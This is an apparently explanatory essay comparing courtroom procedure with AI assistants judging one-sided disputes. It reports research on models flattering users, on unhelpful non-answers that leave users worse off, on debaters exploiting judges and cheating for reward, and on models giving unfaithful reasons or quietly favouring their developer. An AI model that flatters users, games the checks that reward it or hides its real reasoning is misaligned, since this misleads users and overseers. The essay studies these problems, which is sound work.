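The ban on ex parte communications protects the same right. Under Canon 3A(4) of the Judicial Conference's code, a federal judge should not start, allow or consider private communications about a case with one side. She can discuss scheduling with one party if doing so gives that party no advantage, and she can talk to each side separately about a settlement if both agree. If she receives a letter from one side about the merits, she should promptly tell the parties its subject and let them respond.

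Courts sometimes hear only one side, for example when someone is about to move disputed money abroad and a warning would speed him up. To limit the harm, they make the order temporary and require the party who is present to reveal the facts that count against its own case. In an American federal court, a restraining order made without notice normally lasts no more than 14 days. English courts call the duty to reveal those facts full and frank disclosure, and they can cancel an order if the applicant kept something important back. When Rob talks to an assistant, he has no duty to reveal the facts that count against him, and the answer he gets doesn't expire.

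### Who finds the evidence

Suppose the quarrel over the £300 went to a full trial. In an adversarial system, such as the English or American one, Ines and Rob would each look for their own evidence and show the other side the documents they had to disclose. Each would call witnesses, and the other side's lawyer would cross-examine them, looking for gaps and contradictions. The judge would mostly listen and keep order, then decide the case on the evidence the two sides had chosen to present.

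In an inquisitorial system, more common in continental Europe, the judge does much more of this work. She reads the parties' claims, works out which facts matter, asks for the check-in photographs and perhaps appoints an expert on worktops. She questions the witnesses herself, and the lawyers suggest further questions. In a criminal case, an official gathers evidence for and against the accused in a file that the judge usually reads before the trial. Most systems mix the two approaches. English small-claims judges ask many questions, and continental civil judges rely heavily on the parties for evidence.

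Adversarial procedure works badly when the two sides are unequal. If Rob has a barrister and Ines represents herself with a folder of screenshots, the judge may never hear Ines's best point. The judge may also miss a fact that embarrasses both parties, since neither has a reason to mention it. Inquisitorial procedure depends less on the parties' money and more on the judge's open-mindedness. The judge needs a theory of what happened before she can decide what to ask, and she may then look mainly for evidence that supports it. The German law professor Bernd Schünemann tested this with judges and prosecutors in simulated trials. Judges who had read the investigators' file convicted more often than judges who heard the same evidence without it.

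### Fuller and the experiments

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known argument for opposed advocates in a 1958 report written with the lawyer John Randall. He asked readers to imagine an arbiter who has to decide a dispute without advocates. She must build the strongest case for one side, with real sympathy, then do the same for the other, and then give up both roles and judge. Fuller thought hardly anyone could do this. Early on, the facts would start to resemble a familiar kind of case, and the arbiter would label it as one and stop looking, probably without noticing. Opposed lawyers prevent this by holding the case "in suspension between two opposing interpretations", which leaves time to find out what is unusual about it.

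The argument applies well to language models, which learn by continuing familiar patterns. A careless flatmate burning a worktop is a familiar story, so a model may assume the flatmate is to blame without hearing the flatmate's side.

The psychologists John Thibaut and Allan Lind and the law professor Laurens Walker tested the argument in a 1972 experiment. They first led some people to expect guilt by showing them similar cases in which the defendant was clearly at fault. Everyone then heard evidence about a new assault case, either from two people who each presented one side or from one person who presented both. The expectation influenced verdicts less when two people presented the evidence, as Fuller would have predicted.

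In an experiment on how lawyers gather evidence, published in 1973, law students acted as investigators and paid for each fact they uncovered. Those who represented one client searched harder than neutral investigators only when the early facts went against the client. This extra effort protected the weaker side, but it also made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was, so a judge who heard it would have overestimated that side's case.

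The team also studied how fair people thought the procedures were. Students played a business game, faced an accusation of spying on the other team, and had an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial. They rated the adversarial trial as fairer whether they won or lost. Later work found the same preference in France and West Germany, where courts are more inquisitorial, but a 1986 study of Hong Kong students did not find it. In 1990 Lind and two colleagues showed that people felt more fairly treated when they could speak, even after the decision had been made.

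That last result is a reason not to treat a feeling of fairness as evidence of a good decision. An assistant can make Rob feel heard without helping Ines. The early experiments also used a weak version of the inquisitorial judge. The comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška objected in 1975 that this judge only listened, whereas a real continental judge asks questions. Michael Block and colleagues compared the two systems again in 2000. They found that opposing parties exposed a hidden fact more often when the opponent had some idea of it, while a questioning judge did better when only one party knew. Ines knows the weak points in Rob's story, which the assistant does not, because she lived in the flat.

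### An ordinary chat as an ex parte hearing

When Rob asks his assistant who is right in a dispute, he chooses the facts, their order and the adjectives, and nobody cross-examines him. The assistant therefore has the weaknesses of both adversarial and inquisitorial judging. It has only one party's evidence, like a judge when one side doesn't turn up, and nobody stops it from settling on a theory too early.

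*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that measure how far models go to protect a user's self-image. Some of the tests use posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were at fault. One poster left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park with no bins. Other users blamed him, while GPT-4o praised his intention to clean up.

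On average, the eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had blamed him. Gemini 1.5 Flash did so least often, at 18%, but it also blamed 47% of the posters whom the forum had cleared, so it was harsher without being much more accurate. The forum is itself a doubtful standard, because its users, like the models, had heard only one side.

A later version of the test avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers to two accounts of the same conflict. Cheng and colleagues took posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and paired each with a version told by the other person in the conflict. They gave the model each version separately and asked only whether the narrator was at fault. A model that answers no both times has sided with whoever was speaking. Across 11 models, this pair of answers occurred in 48% of the conflicts.

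Other parts of ELEPHANT count reassurance as a sign of sycophancy, and *FIGS* (2026) objects that this treats appropriate warmth like flattery. The two-sided test avoids this problem because it scores only the verdict. But the model must either blame the narrator or clear him, so a model that sensibly finds nobody at fault would count as sycophantic. The paired stories also share most of their facts. Ines would tell a different story from Rob's, one that included the oven, so the two verdicts could easily be further apart than the test suggests.

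### Newer models and the apps people use

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 conflicts with four newer models. They tested each model through both its API and its public website.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
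| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Through the API, three of the four models cleared both sides at rates well below the earlier average, but on the website they were twice or nearly twice as likely to do so. As with GPT-4o's preference for itself, testing only through the API would have understated the problem. DeepSeek's model was much less likely to clear both sides on the website than through the API, so no simple correction to the API results would work for all four.

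Klem and Peters could not identify the cause. One obvious possibility is the standing instructions that companies add to their websites. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model cleared both sides in 19.4% of 1,591 conflicts when instructed to be objective, and in 62.7% when given strongly sycophantic instructions. A developer can evidently make the problem much worse or better with a few lines of text, but instructions to be objective did not eliminate it.

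Reasoning before answering may also help. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short course project from early 2026, Wang found less of this behaviour in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Klem and Peters switched reasoning off in their DeepSeek tests, which may partly explain the 82.3%.

Sycophantic models often seem able to identify what is wrong with the user's conduct. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 200 posts in two versions. The first included a request to assess the narrator's actions, and the second presented the post as the user's own message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical judgments when the narrator was the user, and Llama 3.3 dropped 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare. The request for an assessment in the first version may account for some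 of the gap. When the models also had information about the user's recent mood, most held back more criticism, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. People tend to be upset when they describe a quarrel, so this is probably close to the normal case.

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. People like agreement, so the model learns to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small models with published copies from each stage of training. On a group of ELEPHANT measures that did not include the two-sided test, the models' sycophancy scores rose from 41% to 53% after learning to predict text to about 75% to 84% after instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns from examples of good answers. Preference training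 then changed the scores by at most four points, and lowered two of the three.

If the same is true of large commercial models, developers cannot blame sycophancy entirely on users' preferences, because developers choose the example answers. But the evidence is not conclusive. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of those examples, so some of the sycophancy may have come from that training.

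One-sided support affects the absent party as well as the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. A conversation like that could keep Rob from apologizing to Ines, even if she never sees it.

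### AI debate and the single adviser

One remedy for one-sided argument is to give the other side an advocate. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for the answer it is assigned, whether or not that answer is correct. The judge can question the model but hears no opponent.

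*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and a single adviser on claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. The adviser was more persuasive than that small average change suggests. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of their final answers were still right.

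*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. By design, about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a specific claim, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

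That is good evidence that debate can correct a mistaken judge, though 57.6% is a low score for questions with two possible answers. Pooling several people's votes after the debate, with more weight given to confident voters, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate together did not improve accuracy.

AI judges mostly did not improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the others showed no clear change. The larger models had started with far fewer mistakes than the people, so they had less to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore also gave models false beliefs to start from. GPT-4o then improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

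Discussion made panels of AI judges more accurate when the panels mixed different companies' models, but not when they were copies of one model. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly after they discussed a debate, from 50.9% to 48.1%, while that of mixed panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more readily than incorrect ones. Seven copies of one model bring a much narrower range of experience to a case than seven human judges do.

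### Debate as a reward signal

Developers are interested in debate partly because they train models by rewarding answers that a judge approves, so approving a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well debate prevents this. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a critic said whether it agreed. Neither had to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

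Adding the critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer. Once a critic had spoken, the judges in those pairings also treated its opinion as testimony and stopped checking the answer for themselves.

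The experiment measured the accuracy of the reward without training a model on it. Training adds a risk because a debater rewarded for persuading a judge may learn that judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 with encouraging results. In one, debate training reduced cheating to earn rewards. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

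### When debate helps

Debate has worked most reliably when the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. In several earlier experiments, they argued about a story that the judge had not read, and quoted passages from it. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from advocates finding evidence, as the law students did in 1973.

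The judge must also be able to check what the debaters say. A judge can test a critic's claim that a program fails on a certain input, but not the claim that Ines is a careless person. Moral disagreements about who should pay for a shared flat offer fewer such tests than code does, so the results from programming problems may not carry over to them.

Finally, the debaters need to be evenly matched. Experimenters can arrange this by using two copies of one model, but flatmates may not be able to. If Rob pays for a powerful assistant to argue his case and Ines relies on a free one, their debate will be uneven in the same way as a trial in which only one side has a barrister.

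Rob could ask his assistant to stage a debate between two copies of itself, with one arguing for Ines in her absence. The debate might well expose a weak argument, but it could not produce her photograph of the worktop from the day they moved in, because both copies would have only what Rob had typed.

### When only one side is present

The best remedy is for Rob to invite Ines to write her own account before the assistant says anything about fault. This would take a day or two, and she might refuse. Many people who consult an assistant about a quarrel also do not want the other person to know. The assistant can still do three things without her.

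A model can ask questions, as an inquisitorial judge would, such as whether anyone photographed the worktop when they moved in, how much of the £300 was for the oven, and what Ines says happened. Models are not yet very good at this. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients, whose one-sided stories came from real court cases. GPT-5.5, the strongest, gathered 84% of the relevant facts but asked only 58% of the questions that legal experts wanted. In one dispute over pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected nearly all the facts but built its analysis on the client's theory without first checking whether the employer had promised the bonus. Models did worst with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk.

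Questions take up the user's time and can feel like an accusation. Answering them also means Rob sharing more about Ines, perhaps including her private messages, and she has not agreed to that. An assistant should therefore ask only questions that could change its answer. Two or three would be enough for a dispute about a worktop.

The assistant can also state the absent party's best case. The duty of full and frank disclosure requires a litigant to do this for an absent opponent, and the assistant can do so when the user has not. It might tell Rob that Ines could fairly say that worktops wear out, that the landlord may have charged for age as well as damage, and that the oven was Rob's responsibility too. Rob may find this disloyal when he came for support. The case may also be wrong, since the assistant is guessing, and a confident guess about Ines's motives would be no fairer to Rob than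 his guesses are to her. The assistant should therefore keep to arguments she could make and leave out her character and feelings. Stating her case also disadvantages Ines, because it gives Rob time to prepare answers to arguments she hasn't yet made.

The assistant can then give a conditional verdict: if Ines burnt the worktop during the tenancy, she should pay for that part of the deduction and they should split the cost of the oven, but if the burn was there when they moved in, they should challenge the landlord together. Rob then knows which fact to check, but the answer is longer than "you're right", leaves him with work to do, and helps little if no photograph exists. He can also send Ines only the half that favours him, so the assistant should put both halves in one sentence.

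## The duty to decide and to give reasons

An assistant can give Rob a conditional verdict, but if he sues, the judge has to decide whether Ines owes him money, even if nobody ever photographed the worktop. In most systems the judge also has to explain the decision.

### Why courts may not refuse to decide

Roman law released a judge from a case if he swore that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*). The writer Aulus Gellius describes taking this oath in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation). Around AD 150, when he was newly chosen as a judge, a respectable man claimed before him to have lent money to a notorious cheat, but had no document or witness. Gellius's legal advisers told him to dismiss the claim for lack of proof, while the philosopher Favorinus told him to believe the better man. Gellius could not bring himself to do either, so he swore the oath and was released.

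Lawyers now use the phrase mainly for a court's refusal to decide because the law is unclear. Rabello (2004), in *Non Liquet*, calls it "practically inconceivable" that a judge in a modern legal system would refuse judgment because of doubt. The best-known ban is Article 4 of the French Civil Code, whose 1804 text appears in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024). Under Article 4, a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may be prosecuted for denial of justice. In 1790, the French revolutionaries, who distrusted judges, had required them to refer unclear statutes to the legislature, which caused long delays and left politicians settling private lawsuits. Under the Code, judges must fill the gaps themselves, but Article 5 forbids them to lay down general rules.

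The ban exists mainly because a refusal is rarely neutral. If the judge sends Rob away without a ruling, Ines keeps the money just as if she had won, and Rob has no judgment to appeal. The state also forbids Rob to take the money from her by force, so it owes him another way to settle the claim.

Chief Justice John Marshall gave the duty its most famous American statement in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821). A Virginia court had fined two brothers for selling lottery tickets, and they argued that an act of Congress protected them. Virginia replied that the U.S. Supreme Court could not review the judgment. Marshall held that it could, though the brothers then lost on the merits. However doubtful or difficult a case was, he wrote, "we must decide it, if it be brought before us". He was writing about jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a case, not gaps in the law. But his reasoning is close to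 that of Article 4, because he thought a court had no more right to decline a power it had than to take one it lacked. The rule of necessity, which lets a disqualified judge sit when nobody else can, rests on the same duty.

An important exception to the duty to decide comes from an advisory case. In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In 1996 the judges split seven to seven on part of the answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court said it could not definitively conclude whether a state could lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Several judges objected that this was a non liquet, a finding that the law gives no clear answer. But the opinion was not binding, and no party was waiting for a remedy. The same is largely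 true when an AI assistant advises a user.

### How a judge decides without knowing

A judge who must decide without knowing what happened needs a rule for doubtful cases. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence falls short, and the standard of proof sets how strong the evidence has to be.

Suppose the landlord charged £200 for the burn, and Rob wants Ines to repay his £100 half. After hearing both, the judge puts the probability *p* that Ines burnt the worktop at 60%. Let *a* be the cost of making Ines pay if she did not burn it, and *b* the cost of rejecting Rob's claim if she did. Both are £100 here.

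expected cost of ordering payment = (1 − *p*) × *a* = 0.4 × £100 = £40

expected cost of refusing = *p* × *b* = 0.6 × £100 = £60

Ordering payment is the smaller expected mistake. More generally, the judge should order payment when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, roughly the civil standard of the balance of probabilities. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Criminal courts do not use a number, but the formula shows why they demand more proof than civil courts.

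If the judge thinks the two stories are equally likely, Rob loses, because he is the one asking the court to make somebody pay. Gellius's legal advisers were applying this rule.

If the judge awarded Rob £60 as a compromise, Ines would pay £40 too little 60% of the time and £60 too much the rest of the time, for an average error of £48. Ordering full payment has a lower average error, £40, though it risks a larger single error. Courts generally don't reduce an award to reflect uncertainty about past events. Rob and Ines can agree to a compromise if they like, and an assistant could suggest it.

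Default rules help in a similar way when an agreement doesn't cover the point in dispute. If two flatmates never discussed who pays for damage that neither can explain, a rule that they split the cost equally settles the question. In England, a landlord who wants to keep part of a deposit has to justify the deduction, so if he claims for a damaged worktop but has no record of its condition at check-in, he will often lose his claim against both flatmates.

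### When an assistant should decline

An assistant that is 60% sure Ines burnt the worktop does not have to answer yes. It can tell Rob that she probably did, say how sure it is, and list what he might do next. Because its answer binds no one, it can also wait or decline to answer. Judges lack some of this freedom, and an assistant that imitated a court's finality would leave out useful information.

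The assistant should decline to rule when only one of the two has asked for a ruling. It can still advise Rob, but it has no mandate to decide what Ines owes. If they both agree to accept its decision, they may stop negotiating because they expect an answer, so the assistant should then refuse only for a reason it could have given before they agreed, such as its developer's interest in the outcome.

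Missing facts are a good reason to wait if somebody can find them. Once Rob has established that no photograph exists, asking for one again only avoids the question. The assistant should then say who would bear the burden of proof and what follows from that.

Waiting also tends to help one side. Suppose the landlord paid the remaining £900 of the deposit to Ines, and she is holding all of it until she and Rob agree about the deductions, so delay suits her. Even if Rob had to bear the whole £300 deduction, he would be owed £300 of his £600, and Ines has no reason to hold that part back. An assistant could easily work this out, and would be leaving it out if it told Rob only that there were two sides to the story.

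A deadline makes an unhelpful answer more harmful. If the flatmates have a few weeks left to challenge the landlord through a deposit scheme, an assistant that keeps saying "it depends" may let him keep money he could not have justified keeping. Before declining to answer, the assistant should check what will happen if nobody acts and who would gain. The developer may also gain, since vague answers seldom provoke complaints and delay mostly harms users.

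### Where a model has to decide

Some organisations use models in jobs where declining to decide is not really possible. A student whose essay gets no mark cannot pass the course. A post that a moderation system declines to judge still either stays up or comes down. An insurance customer whose claim sits in a queue has not been paid. In these jobs somebody has to choose a threshold and a default outcome, and should choose them openly.

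Different decisions need different standards of evidence, even within the same job. A school might let a model award a borderline mark on fairly weak evidence, but it should require much stronger evidence before accusing a student of cheating. Insurance law already divides the burden of proof between customers, who generally have to show that the policy covers their loss, and insurers, who have to show that an exclusion applies.

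A model in such a job can usually refer a case to a person, which a judge cannot do so easily. The formula above shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a model thinks a £400 claim for a stolen phone is 80% likely to be genuine. The expected error is £80 if it pays and £320 if it refuses. If an employee could settle the claim reliably for £25, the model should refer it. For a £100 phone, the expected error of paying is only £20, so the model should pay. But an insurer that counts only its own money will get a different result, because a wrongful refusal costs it nothing unless the customer complains.

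The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove a post to give the user specific reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. They must also let the user complain, and may not leave the complaint entirely to an automated system.

### What reasons are for

Lon Fuller thought that people take part in a lawsuit in a distinctive way. Whereas voters take part in an election by voting, the parties to a lawsuit present proofs and arguments to someone who must decide on the basis of them. Fuller did not think written reasons were strictly essential, but without them the parties have to take it on faith that the judge understood and considered their arguments. If Ines says the worktop was already worn and the judgment never mentions wear, she has grounds for thinking that the judge did not consider her argument.

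Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, pointed out in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons* that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Suppose the judge makes Ines pay "because people should pay for what they damage". That reason also covers the floor Rob scratched. The judge could still rule in Rob's favour, but she would have to explain why. Giving reasons therefore commits a judge to a rule, which is also a drawback, because a rule that looks sensible in one quarrel may turn out badly in the next. Juries avoid this problem by not giving reasons.

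A party who wants to appeal needs reasons most. If a judge orders Ines to pay £100 because of a photograph of somebody else's kitchen, she can challenge that mistake only if the judge gives reasons that show it. Writing reasons may also improve the decision. In a 2026 ruling on an arbitrator's use of AI, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court quoted an earlier remark that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it.

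Reasons matter even more for an assistant than for a judge, because an assistant's verdict has no legal force. Rob has to obey a judge even if she explains her ruling badly, but he has no cause to follow an assistant unless it gives good reasons or he trusts it on other grounds, such as its record on similar questions.

### Decisions that rest on invented authorities

In the Quebec case, a care provider called Osman claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for 23 months in which it said beds had stood ready. Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to put a dispute in writing. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but Osman did not send its notice of dispute until August 2024. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten. He held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late in August 2025.

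Osman and its trade association then tried to look up the authorities in Jeanniot's award. They could not find the scholarly article he cited, and the three court decisions and one arbitration award did not exist. He had used no other authorities to support his own reasoning. In April 2026 the court annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Applying the ordinary civil standard, it found that he had more likely than not delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to check the result.

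A Quebec court cannot annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Jeanniot's ruling would probably have stood if he had reached it through his own bad reasoning. The parties had agreed to accept his judgment, mistakes included, and the court held that they were entitled to have him make the decision himself.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports that Jeanniot gave a trade journal a different account. He said he wrote the award from his own assessment and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The invented citations are about as consistent with his account as with the court's. They are strong evidence that AI supplied the support for the decision, but weaker evidence that it made the decision. Still, his account does not justify upholding the award. If he added the authorities after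 making up his mind, they were not his reasons, and Osman could not have learned from them why it lost.

The court said that an award might stand if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor point, according to extracts published by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* likewise interprets the ruling as allowing arbitrators to use AI if they check its output.

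The Supreme Court of India took a stricter position in July in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal had relied on six precedents with invented citations or passages, and an appeal tribunal had repeated the list without noticing the fabrications. The court set both rulings aside and declared that a judgment resting on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the outcome.

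That rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it also punishes a party who did nothing wrong. The bank said that its lawyers had not cited the false cases, yet it lost a ruling it had held for almost two years. Such delay usually helps a debtor, which is presumably why the court asked the tribunal to decide again within about two weeks. Quebec's approach takes more work in each case but seems fairer, since the outcome depends on how much the false authorities mattered.

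South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (Wright, 2026) shows how a decision can survive errors in the ruling. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ruled against him and ordered that the children stay at the private school while he appealed. The ruling that kept them there contained a dozen errors, including wrong citations and passages stitched together from different cases. It cited a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*, five times.

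Three judges heard the father's appeal in May and gave judgment on July 31, 2026, all upholding the order. Judge Wright, for the majority, thought the order correct and saw no need to discuss AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but worked it out afresh from real cases, because "names of non-existent cases are not law". She called AI the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* citation, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. He had not had a chance to explain himself, and she thought it improper to question him privately. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that this violated the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court.

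Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* notes that this remark does not bind later courts. Few litigants will be able to use it anyway, because judges' deliberations are confidential and guidance in England and New Zealand does not oblige judges to disclose their use of AI. Fabricated citations revealed the acting judge's use of AI, but such use will become harder to detect as models get better at citing real cases correctly. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution from AI, which would help if they complied.

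Courts have dealt with human assistants for much longer than with AI. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an arbitration award as a trainee in 1999, on the arbitrator's instructions. The losing party went to court when it found out. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. He had told Milo his views before the drafting began, and he revised the draft afterwards. An arbitrator who asks a model what to think and then tidies up the answer starts from the model's conclusion instead of his own.

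### Whether a model's reasons are its real ones

When a model makes a decision, its written reasons may be sound and still have had little to do with its answer, a problem that checking citations will not reveal. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models short stories about two people, with a weak clue pointing to one of them, and then moved the clue to the other. Models sometimes blamed the same person both times, the one who fitted a stereotype. In their explanations, they relied on the clue when it supported that choice and gave a reason to discount it when it did not, an inconsistency that anyone who read only one explanation would have missed.

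Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are better at disclosing the reasons for their answers but still not reliable. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, without using hints, asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, and then asked the reverse in a separate conversation. GPT-4o mini showed a pattern of contradictory answers, each with its own justification, on 13% of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on did so on 0.04%.

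These models are now old, but Betley and colleagues' 2026 tests suggest that the problem persists. Newer Claude models shifted their estimates to suit Anthropic or a good cause and seldom disclosed it. Harder tasks give some grounds for optimism. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, it has difficulty hiding what it is doing, because the written steps are part of the calculation. Deciding who should pay for a worktop doesn't require written steps, so a model can probably reach a verdict at once and write the argument afterwards, as people often do.

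Human judges may rationalise too, and an unfaithful reason still has some value. Rob can assess the argument that worktops wear out without knowing whether it influenced the model's decision. But he cannot rely on it as the commitment that Schauer described. If the model really favoured Rob because he was the user, Ines cannot use its stated rule about wear and tear to predict what it will say when she asks.

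Rob can make a rough check himself. If the assistant says that its verdict depends on the worktop's age, he can ask again in a new conversation, changing only the age. If the verdict stays the same, it probably rests on something else. Just asking the assistant whether it meant what it said is not enough, because the answer would come from the same process as the explanation.

### Whether people accept a machine's decision

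People say they want human judges. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, collected surveys in which 70% of the public approved of AI in a supporting role in the courts, but only 2% had high trust in it for key decisions. In another survey, 96% of legal professionals, who have an interest in the answer, thought that letting AI represent clients in court would go too far.

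*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to bring a case before one. They trusted the algorithm least in emotionally complicated cases. A quarrel between former flatmates might well be one, even if only £100 is at stake.

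In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether better procedure would make AI judges seem fairer. Participants rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than the same proceedings before a human, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when people could understand its decision. In some conditions, participants rated an AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one. Their preference for human judges seemed to come mostly from a belief that humans were more accurate and thorough, and less from a feeling that a machine could not understand the parties. If so, acceptance may grow as people see models decide well.

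Participants in both studies judged imaginary cases and had nothing to lose. People who have just lost a real claim may be less forgiving. Both studies also predate today's assistants. Using explanations to win acceptance is a further problem, because an explanation can reassure people without accurately describing how the decision was made. A developer could make its model's rulings more popular by improving the explanations without changing the decisions. An appeal to a human would guard against this only if the reviewer went back to the evidence. India's appeal tribunal had the first tribunal's reasons and copied the invented cases from them.

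## Deciding no more than necessary

A court that has to decide between Rob and Ines can still choose how broadly to rule. It can hold that Ines owes £100 for this burn, or it can announce a rule for everyone who shares a kitchen. American lawyers discuss this choice as a matter of judicial restraint, but they also use that term for several other practices, only some of which make sense for an assistant.

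### Whether to decide

Most courts must rule on the cases people bring, but the U.S. Supreme Court now chooses nearly all of its cases. In a 1961 article on what he called the "passive virtues", Yale law professor Alexander Bickel defended the Court's ways of staying out of a dispute. In his view, a court asked to review a law could strike it down, uphold it or do neither. Upholding a bad law gives it the court's approval, so a court that isn't ready to strike the law down may do less harm by turning the case away. It might hold, for example, that the challenger has suffered no injury or has sued too early.

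*Naim v. Naim* was a hard test of that argument. Virginia's courts had annulled the marriage of a Chinese sailor and a white woman under the state's ban on interracial marriage, and the husband had a legal right to appeal. In 1956, less than two years after ruling against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal on a weak technical ground. The Justices seem to have feared that a decision in his favour would strengthen southern resistance to *Brown*. Bickel defended the dismissal, and Virginia's ban lasted until 1967.

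Levinson (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, thinks the Court shamefully distorted the law to avoid that case. He recalls the law professor Gerald Gunther's gibe that Bickel believed in "100% principle" but only "20% of the time". Gunther's point was that the rules on who may sue, and when, are themselves law, so a court that bends them for tactical reasons is acting without principle. Bickel's defenders can answer that courts have limited power to make people obey, and that the Court protected *Brown* by waiting. Perhaps it did, but the husband lost his marriage without the Supreme Court ruling on the merits of the ban.

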